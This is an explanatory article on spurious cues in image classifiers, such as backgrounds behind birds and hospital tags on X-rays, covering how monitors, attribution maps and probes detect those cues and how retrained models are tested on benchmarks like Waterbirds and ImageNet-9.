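# Retraining image models against a learned monitor to remove spurious cues, and whether the correction generalises

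## What is a spurious cue, and what does it mean to retrain against a monitor?

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training images but does not determine it. Image classifiers often learn to rely on such cues. For example, many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes how a classifier can learn the drain as a sign of the disease and then become less accurate on patients who have not yet been treated. The feature that should determine the label, here the state of the lung, is called the core feature.

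One remedy is to retrain the classifier against a monitor. A monitor is anything that researchers fit to data or compute from the model to detect whether the cue is present or the model is using it. They then train the classifier further so that the monitor's reading falls while the classifier still does its task. They hope the classifier will rely on the core feature instead.

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The outputs are called the layer's activations. The network uses the final activations to compute one score per class, then picks the class with the highest score as the label.

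Training sets a model's weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how badly the model's scores miss the correct label of an image. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The training program shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many batches of images. Many monitors use the gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel or an activation, which measures how strongly the score responds to changes in it.

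Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training images. The loss depends only on how well the model's predictions match the labels, so background forest is as useful as a bird's feathers if it lowers the loss equally well.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. Someone who wants to sort bird pictures by habitat needs the background, and for that task the bird would be the spurious cue. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from the way people collected the images, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.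 The problem goes by several names, including shortcut learning, Clever Hans behaviour and confounding. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one name mostly cite others who use it too.

### Waterbirds, groups and two kinds of accuracy

The usual test bed is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* from two older image collections, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The water scenes show ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.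 In the validation and test images, each kind is split evenly between land and water.

A group is all the images that share one class and one state of the cue, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists the group sizes in the training set of 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

A smaller example shows why groups matter. It has 1,000 training images in two equal classes, with a cue that matches the label in 98% of each class, the same composition Delzer and Bender used in their experiments. The example compares a model that uses only the cue with one that uses only the core feature.

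| Group | Images | Accuracy, cue only | Accuracy, core feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, cue matches | 490 | 100% | 100% |
| Class A, cue does not match | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Class B, cue does not match | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Class B, cue matches | 490 | 100% | 100% |

On data with this make-up, the cue-only model classifies 980 of 1,000 images correctly, or 98%. Testing it on new images from the same source would give the same misleadingly high score. On a test set with four equal groups, it scores 50%, no better than chance.

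Two measures reveal the failure. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 0%. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the unweighted mean of the groups' accuracies, here 50%. Papers on Waterbirds often report an "average accuracy" that is neither of these. Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group's accuracy by the group's share of the skewed training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 56 training images, about 1.2% of the set, so a 40-point drop in that group's accuracy lowers the average by less than half a point.

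Their results support this. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, that had been pretrained on other photographs. Standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% WGA. However, WGA varied widely with the training settings. When they stopped after a single pass over the data, it was only 6.7%, while average accuracy was still 93.8%. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 73.8% WGA from standard training of the same kind of network on a close copy of the dataset. A correction that raises WGA to 80% may therefore be a large gain or a small one, depending on the baseline.

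Waterbirds also has limits as a benchmark. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spawrious* that a model can often guess correctly when there are only two classes, and that every setting in the test images also appears in training. Researchers still use Waterbirds, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on the original and on a version with corrected labels.

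### Why the labels may not settle the matter

In the example of 1,000 images, the 20 exceptions provide some evidence against the cue. But a large network can memorise them and rely on the background for the other images, which gives it as low a training loss as recognising the birds would. Sagawa and colleagues' standard models classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy in the worst group at test time.

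When there are no exceptions, the cue and the label agree in every training image. This is called perfect confounding, and it means the labels can't show whether a classifier relies on the cue or on the intended feature. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that sorts these pictures by animal and one that sorts them by background would both be right every time. Both belong to what the paper calls the set of near-optimal models, which contains every model whose expected loss on the training distribution is below some small ε. Adding a million more pictures of cows on grass would remove neither classifier from the set, but a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would remove the one that uses background.

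In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its current name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. If that performance is the only criterion, which of these models it returns is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training models that differed only in incidental choices, such as the random seed. In computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, the models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests for particular weaknesses.

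They distinguish this from a harder case, which they call structural. Surgeons draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that is not in the photograph. If it does, the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. A correction that removes the cue then lowers accuracy on images like the training images. Under underspecification it need not, because another model does equally well without the cue.

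Standard training tends to pick the feature that is easier to learn or less noisy, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A forest is often easier to learn than a bill, so the bird and the background don't have equal chances, even if the choice between them is arbitrary. With perfectly confounded Waterbirds images, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 38.4% worst-group accuracy (WGA) after standard training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built their own version with 2,066 training birds and a newer network, DINOv2, and measured 51.6%. A model that used only the background would score close to 0% on mismatched images, so both networks probably used the bird to some extent but gave the background more weight.

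### Adding the monitor to the loss

If the labels leave the choice open, something else has to close it. Fel and colleagues state the requirement as a constraint: find the weights θ that minimise the task loss R(θ), subject to the monitor's reading ω(θ) staying below a tolerance. In practice one usually adds the reading to the loss as a penalty:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · ω(θ)

R is the ordinary loss on the labels. ω, the monitor's reading, is zero or positive and grows with the presence or use of the cue. The researcher picks λ, which sets how much a unit of ω counts relative to a unit of R. Setting λ to zero gives standard training. When λ is positive, each training step follows the gradient of both terms, which moves the weights towards both fewer errors and a lower reading.

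As an invented example, suppose that under perfect confounding a background classifier and a bird classifier both have a task loss of 0.01, with monitor readings of 0.80 and 0.05 respectively. Standard training favours neither, but any positive λ makes the bird classifier the better solution. Now suppose the structural case, where the classifier that uses the cue has a task loss of 0.05 and the one that avoids it 0.15. With the same monitor readings, the second has the lower total loss only if λ exceeds 0.10 divided by 0.75, or about 0.13. Too large a λ also does harm, because it can favour a network that gives every picture the same score. Such a network does not respond to the cue, so its penalty is zero.

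The idea dates back to at least 2017, when Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient of the model's output with respect to selected parts of the input, partly on the basis of experts' annotations. Later monitors used attribution maps, directions in the activations or the output of a second network. Each method needs a source of supervision other than the class labels. Fel and colleagues used images of 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, without using the birds' labels. These pairs show what changes when only the background changes, information that a perfectly confounded training set lacks.

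The penalty also means that the model is, in the words of Fel and colleagues, "optimized against the very instrument used to observe it". Before retraining, a high reading is evidence that the cue is there. Retraining then adjusts the weights to lower that reading. This can stop the model from using the background, but it can also change the activations so that the monitor no longer registers the background while the model still uses it. A low reading after retraining is therefore weaker evidence that the cue is gone than the same reading from a model never trained against that monitor.

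### Reliance and encoding

What a low reading should mean also depends on the difference between encoding a cue and relying on it. A model encodes a cue if one can read the cue from its activations. It relies on the cue if changing the cue changes the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening program, which may represent an applicant's gender internally but should give the same score if only the gender changes. Likewise, a bird classifier should return the same label if only the background changes.

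A model can encode a feature without relying on it. Suppose a network's last layer has two activations, one that tracks the bird and one that tracks the background, and the waterbird score is 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. The model encodes both features and relies on both. If the 2 is changed to a 0, the model relies only on the bird, but the second activation still distinguishes forest from lake.

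Researchers test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, warns that an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which later layers may never use.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network can also encode the core feature well and still rely on it too little. Their ResNet-50, trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 38.4%. When they tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey, its WGA was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start, so it had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as it could have. They also found that the class scores on Waterbirds are close to a sum of two parts,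 one from the bird and one from the background, which explains how a strong background signal can outweigh a correct signal from the bird.

Pretraining may have helped there, since the network had already seen many photographs. The same study therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature. When the two always agreed in training, WGA was 0%. But a simple classifier fitted to the final activations, using balanced data, recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was less accurate when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, so a network trained under perfect confounding does not always learn a difficult core feature.

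For many datasets, then, models rely on a spurious cue largely because of how the last layer weights the features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that training on the worst group's loss outperforms standard training mostly because it produces better last-layer weights, and only slightly because it produces better features. Retraining only the last layer on balanced images can remove much of the reliance on the cue. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that the cue remains as readable in the features as before, because the earlier layers have not changed.

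A correction can thus target either the model's reliance on the cue or its encoding of the cue, and each needs a different test. To test reliance, one swaps the background and checks whether the output changes. To test encoding, one trains a new monitor, called a refitted monitor, on the corrected model's activations. Even if the refitted monitor still detects the background, the correction may have ended the model's reliance on it, since a model can encode information that does not affect its output.

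## How is a monitor made, and does it find the right cue?

A monitor needs information beyond the class labels, and a person has to supply it. They may mark where the cue lies in an image, label which images contain it, or look through groups of images that the model seems to classify in the same way.

### Attribution maps and masks

An attribution map scores each image region by how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest kind is the input gradient, which scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel.

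Grad-CAM works on a late layer instead. In a convolutional network, such a layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid of numbers that show how strongly some pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid and uses that average as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the image's size. The map is smoother than an input gradient but blurrier, since the grid may have only 7 by 7 cells.

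Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It starts with the class score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j in one layer, and z_ij is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to neuron j. If a neuron has relevance 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below, those two neurons get relevance 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

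Gradients and LRP can weight the same activations differently, because a gradient measures how much the score would change if an activation changed, while LRP measures how much the activation's present value contributed to the score. In the earlier example, the waterbird score is 3 times a bird activation plus 2 times a background activation. If the bird activation is 1 and the background activation is 0.5, the gradients are 3 and 2, but the contributions are 3 and 1.

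An attribution map can serve as a monitor if someone supplies a mask marking the irrelevant region. The monitor's reading is the amount or share of attribution inside the mask. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used the share in *Navigating Neural Space*. They pasted a timestamp into 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs and trained a network on the collection. On average, 62% of the attribution fell on the timestamp.

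A mask is easy to make when the cue always sits in the same corner, but it takes a lot of work when someone has to outline a bird in thousands of pictures. Some cues have no location. Pahde and colleagues also brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age class, and they reported no share of relevance for that cue because there was no region to mark.

### Sorting images by the model's strategy

Masks require someone to know the cue already. Lapuschkin and colleagues devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find cues that nobody has listed. It clusters attribution maps to group images that the model classified for similar reasons.

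The program first shrinks LRP maps for many images, usually of one class, to a common size, then computes the similarity between each pair. In one common choice, given by Delzer and Bender, maps h_i and h_j have similarity exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), and the program keeps only each map's similarities to its nearest neighbours. The result is a graph whose points are the maps and whose links are weighted by similarity.

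Next, the program computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph. If the graph falls into four nearly separate pieces, four eigenvalues lie close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. This jump, the eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are. The eigenvectors give each map a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to group the maps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots these coordinates in two dimensions so that a person can inspect the groups.

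A person must then look at the clusters and judge which ones reflect a spurious cue. Each judgement gives all the images in that cluster a cue label, which other monitors and corrections can use.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier they examined, an older type that is not a neural network, recognised many horses by a source tag that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four clusters. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

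In a more telling case, a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. The padding was there only to make the pictures square, and around aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they checked the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand, but found it with SpRAy. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

Clustering can also use maps from deeper layers, which helps when two cues overlap in the image, such as texture and colour. But clustering needs enough images of each strategy to form a cluster, and Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance.

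### Three ways to compute a concept direction

A concept direction is a direction in a layer's activations along which images with and without the cue differ. To compute one, a person labels each image t = 1 if the cue is present and t = 0 if not, and the program records the layer's activations for that image as a list of numbers, a. There are three common ways to estimate the direction from t and a.

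**Linear-classifier vector.** Fit a linear classifier that predicts t from a, and take its weights h. In the ridge-regression version, h and an offset b minimise

Σ_i (t_i − h·a_i − b)² + λ‖h‖²

where λ here sets how strongly the fit discourages large weights. Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between the two sets of images, are the more usual choice.

**Pattern vector.** For each activation, divide its covariance with the cue label by the label's variance:

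h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

**Difference of means.** Subtract the average activations without the cue from the average with it:

h = mean(a | t = 1) − mean(a | t = 0)

With 0/1 labels, the last two are identical, as Pahde and colleagues prove. If n₁ of n images have the cue and n₀ do not, the covariance equals n₁n₀/n² times the difference of means, and the variance of t is n₁n₀/n². Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves the difference of means.

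The linear-classifier vector can point in a different direction from the pattern vector, because it comes from predicting the label from the activations, whereas the pattern vector comes from predicting the activations from the label. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sticking plaster in a skin photograph raises activation 1 by one unit. The lighting raises both activation 1 and activation 2 by the same amount, which varies from photograph to photograph.

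The plaster changes only activation 1, so the difference of means is (1, 0). But the best detector has weights (1, −1), 45 degrees from the difference of means, because subtracting activation 2 from activation 1 cancels the lighting and leaves only the plaster's effect. In general, if the weight on activation 1 is 1, the weight on activation 2 that best cancels the shared variation is −cov(a₁, a₂)/var(a₂), computed among images with the same cue label.

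This difference matters for a monitor, which often measures the gradient of the class score along h. The result should be zero if the model ignores the cue. Suppose a model's score is activation 1 plus activation 2. Adding a plaster raises the score by one, so the model relies on the plaster. But the score's gradient is (1, 1), so along the detector's direction, (1, −1), the monitor measures 1 − 1 = 0 and misses the reliance completely. Along the difference of means, it correctly measures 1.

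Scale causes a similar problem. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 also multiplies the cue's effect on it by 1,000, but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic classifier by 1,000.

Pahde and colleagues tested the estimators on images they had both with and without the cue, so that they could measure the true change in activations. These were the skin photographs with timestamps, the brightened X-rays and a set of synthetic birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern vector was closer to the true direction than the vector from a support vector machine, but the support vector machine was better at separating images with the cue from those without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend vectors from linear classifiers for detecting a cue and pattern vectors for measuring or correcting a model's sensitivity to it.

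None of the estimators alone can separate a cue from the class it accompanies. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the pictures with a water background show waterbirds, but only 1.6% of those with a land background do. If one activation were 1 for water and 0 for land, and another were 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, the difference of means between water and land pictures would be 1 on the first and 0.84 on the second. A penalty on the direction defined by these differences would discourage the model from using the bird almost as much as from using the background.

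For this reason, Delzer and Bender advise fitting the direction within a single class, for example by comparing landbirds on water with landbirds on land. Under perfect confounding, no class contains both backgrounds, so someone has to find or make extra images. The 64 birds that Fel and colleagues showed on both land and water serve this purpose.

### Cues that the user does not already suspect

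Most demonstrations of these tools involve a cue that the researchers knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the case where the user does not know the cue. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

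They first checked that the models relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the cue in training. They classed a model as spurious if its prediction switched in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it switched in fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

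They then computed explanations for both kinds of model using four gradient-based attribution methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They also tested TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity along concept directions the user has chosen, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

Attribution maps were compared using an image-similarity score on which two unrelated natural pictures get less than 0.005. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 were treated as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

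The attribution maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays, depending on the attribution method. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. On the dog photographs, the similarity between input gradients and the ideal tag-only map was 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the spurious model. With the other three methods, similarity was higher for the spurious model, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. Highlighting on the tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model used it. For the same reason, a penalty on attribution inside a mask may apply to a model that does not rely on the cue.

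To simulate a user who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without it. For the tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 with three of the attribution methods and 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. On their own scale, the lower scores mean that the maps differed considerably, so the maps may have contained some trace of the defect. But someone auditing a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and a map of an image without the tag cannot point to the tag.

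TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts specifically, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the results for the spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

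| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without the warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating by one point relative to the normal model, which suggests that participants noticed something. But the rating was still in the middle of the scale, where a developer might well deploy the model.

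Later work is more mixed. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) found that two methods, SHAP and Attri-Net, could reliably identify faulty behaviour. SHAP scores a feature by how much the output changes, on average, when the feature is added to others. Attri-Net is a classifier designed to be interpretable. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither method, so the two results are compatible.

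*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods. It discusses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. These have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often fail on out-of-distribution data. Work on better tools continues with *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for finding unanticipated associations in models that combine images and text.

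Attribution maps can expose a cue nobody suspected, as they did with the aeroplane padding. In that case, the inspected images contained the cue, and the program compared a whole class of images at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the finding by changing the padding. Like swapping the background behind a bird, this tests whether the model relies on the cue.

### When a probe learns the wrong feature

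Even after someone has named and labelled the cue, a monitor fitted to data can pick up spurious correlations of its own. A probe meant to detect water may learn to detect waterbirds, since the two usually occur together.

This is expected when the background is hard to read from the activations and the bird offers extra information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it can happen even when the cue's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. Their proof is for linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If the core feature also separates those nearest examples correctly, a probe that gives it some weight has a larger margin than one that ignores it.

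Four invented pictures illustrate the proof. Each has a background activation, positive for water, and a bird activation, positive for waterbirds.

| Picture | Background | Bird | Background + bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, faint water | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Landbird, strong water | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Landbird, faint land | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Waterbird, strong land | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The background activation alone identifies every background correctly, with a margin of 1. The sum of the bird and background activations does too, with a larger margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Maximising the margin therefore gives the bird as much weight as the background.

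The error matters when someone uses the probe to correct the model. Null-space projection fits a probe for the cue, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats this with a new probe. In the example, deleting the direction (1, 1) moves both the waterbird on faint water and the landbird on faint land to (0, 0). Later layers then can't distinguish the two images, although their bird activations were opposite before the deletion.

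Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on text. In one task, a classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue was negation words such as "never". They first trained classifiers on data in which the cue did not vary, so the classifiers did not use it and a sound correction should have left them unchanged. But whenever the cue and the label were correlated in the data used for the probe, repeated projection reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

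Stopping early was not a safe remedy. On a synthetic task where the cue and the label agreed in 80% of cases, the researchers examined the classifier when its accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing the cue shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the correction.

They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the probe to detect the cue while training the main model to make the probe fail. On the contradiction task, this reduced the model's reliance on the cue, but much of that reliance remained. On the other three datasets, it did not significantly reduce reliance, and it could make a classifier start using a cue it had previously ignored.

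One problem is that the probe's accuracy is a poor measure of success. If background and bird agree in 90% of pictures, a probe with information only about the bird can still predict the background correctly 90% of the time. An accuracy of 90% after training is therefore consistent with the cue being gone but doesn't prove it. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that a representation that still contains the cue can give the probe exactly the same accuracy as one without the cue, while performing better on the main task.

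Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a measure that does not depend on a probe. It uses the minority groups, where the cue and the label disagree:

spuriousness score = |1 − (classifier's minority accuracy / clean classifier's minority accuracy)|

If a clean classifier gets 90% of these examples right and the corrected one 72%, the score is 0.2. The clean classifier is trained on data with only one state of the cue, for example only pictures with water backgrounds. This again requires some exceptions in the training data, since under perfect confounding every picture with a water background would show a waterbird.

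The experiments used language models, and the proofs assume fixed activations and a linear probe. However, the margin argument does not depend on the input being text, so it also applies to image activations that meet the same conditions.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a further bias in linear probes, which tend to give more influence to directions in which the activations vary a lot. If one feature has a standard deviation of 5 and another of 1, the first needs only a fifth of the weight to move the probe's output by the same amount per standard deviation. Both the margin criterion and the usual penalty on large weights count squared weights, so the first feature adds 1/25 as much to either.

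Whitening removes this advantage by centring the activations, removing the correlations between them and rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. It needs no cue labels. On Waterbirds, whitening the activations of a ResNet-50 raised the probe's worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 13.5 percentage points. Merely rescaling each activation separately did worse than no preprocessing. Whitening made no significant difference on the contradiction task, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature there.

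These probes predicted the bird, not the background, so the gain was in classification rather than monitoring. By the same reasoning, whitening could help or hurt a monitor. It should help if the bird varies more in the activations than the background does, because a background probe will then tend to pick up the bird. If the background varies more, the bias already favours the background, and whitening would remove that advantage.

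## How can one tell whether a correction worked outside the training data?

Retraining lowers the monitor's reading by design, so researchers need other evidence to judge a correction. The weakest is a better-looking attribution map. Stronger evidence comes, in increasing order, from tests with the known cue removed or swapped, with groups of equal size, with the cue in a new form, and with images from a new source, such as another hospital. The stronger tests also change more about the images at once, so when a model fails one, it is harder to tell whether the cue was the reason.

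### Attribution maps

A map that highlighted the background before the correction and highlights the bird afterwards is easy to produce, and is weak evidence that the correction worked. Delzer and Bender point out that a map can look right because that image does not contain the cue, so someone would have to inspect many maps before concluding that the model never uses it. Maps can also improve while the model relies on the cue as much as before. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give a two-feature example in which the gradient along the cue is close to zero at every training point, yet the decision still depends on the cue between those points.

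### Removing or swapping the known cue

Editing the image tests the model's behaviour directly. The simplest edit removes the cue, but a biased model can still pass this test. For example, the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained under perfect confounding did well on birds against a plain grey background but badly on ordinary test images. Removing the cue tests whether the model can recognise the core feature on its own, but not whether a misleading cue would still override that feature.

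A blank region can also act as a cue. In the pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black top half looks more like a 1. A network that uses only the top half may therefore label a picture as a 1 when that half is blank.

Researchers sometimes test a correction by removing the spurious cue because they have no better test. Heo and colleagues studied photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, which standard models had learned to classify using the laboratory background. They had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they tested on images with the background filled in with the training set's average pixel value. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 54.8% with standard training to 80.1% with their best method. They note that any method that reduces the model's reliance on the background can do well on this test.

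Swapping the cue is stricter, because the edited image then contains evidence for the wrong class. It also helps to measure the change in the class score and not only in the label. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare each image x with a matched image x′ that lacks the original cue:

Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x′)

Here c is the class the model predicts for x, and z_c is its score. Suppose the waterbird score falls from 5 to 3 when an edit removes the water, while the landbird score stays at 2. The model still predicts waterbird, but Δ = 2 shows that it relied on the water. Wang and Lu discard pairs where the edit failed, altered other content or left conspicuous traces, since any of these could change the score too.

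### ImageNet-9: separating the background from the editing

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a way to control for traces of editing. They merged some of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class.

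The background gap is a model's accuracy on "Mixed-Same" images minus its accuracy on "Mixed-Rand" images. In both sets, objects were cut out with a segmentation program called GrabCut and pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs, whose own objects had been covered with tiles of background. The new background comes from a photograph of the same class in Mixed-Same images and of a random class in Mixed-Rand images.

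The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on ImageNet photographs from the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
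| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but the one trained on nine classes depends much more on the background. The table also shows why Mixed-Same is needed. The ImageNet-trained network loses 13.9 points between the originals and Mixed-Same, even though the background still matches the class. Someone who compared the originals only with Mixed-Rand would see a 19.9-point drop and might blame all of it on misleading backgrounds.

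The gap is an average over random backgrounds, so it can hide severe failures. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object and found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the model predict the background's class.

A network trained on Mixed-Rand images is an example of a successful correction on this benchmark. It was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand test images than a network trained on the original photographs, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that contained the correct object. It was less accurate than the other network on the original photographs, where the background helps.

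### Salient ImageNet: marking core and spurious regions

ImageNet-9 tests only backgrounds, but Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for any kind of spurious cue that has a location in the image. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because the last hidden layer of such a network tends to have neurons that respond to recognisable visual patterns. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the class score.

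For each neuron, five crowd workers then saw the five images that activated it most strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted. They judged whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer was used. Workers marked 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious. For each neuron, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 images that activated it most within the class and used its activation map as a soft mask. This gave 52,521 images with core or spurious regions marked.

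*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the collection to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and more than a million masks. A pattern can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, mountains are core for "volcano" but spurious for "Alpine ibex".

To test a model, one adds random noise to a marked region and measures how much accuracy falls. Singla and Feizi used noise rather than black patches because models had not seen black patches in training, which alone might lower accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any one core region, such as the head.

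The masks cover only what five neurons per class respond to, so they miss some spurious cues. Singla and Feizi also warn that their approach may not find cues without a location.

### Relative core sensitivity

Singla and colleagues combine two accuracies into one measure. Core accuracy, C, is the model's accuracy with noise everywhere except the core region, and spurious accuracy, S, is its accuracy with noise on the core region. A model that relies on the core region should have a high C and a low S.

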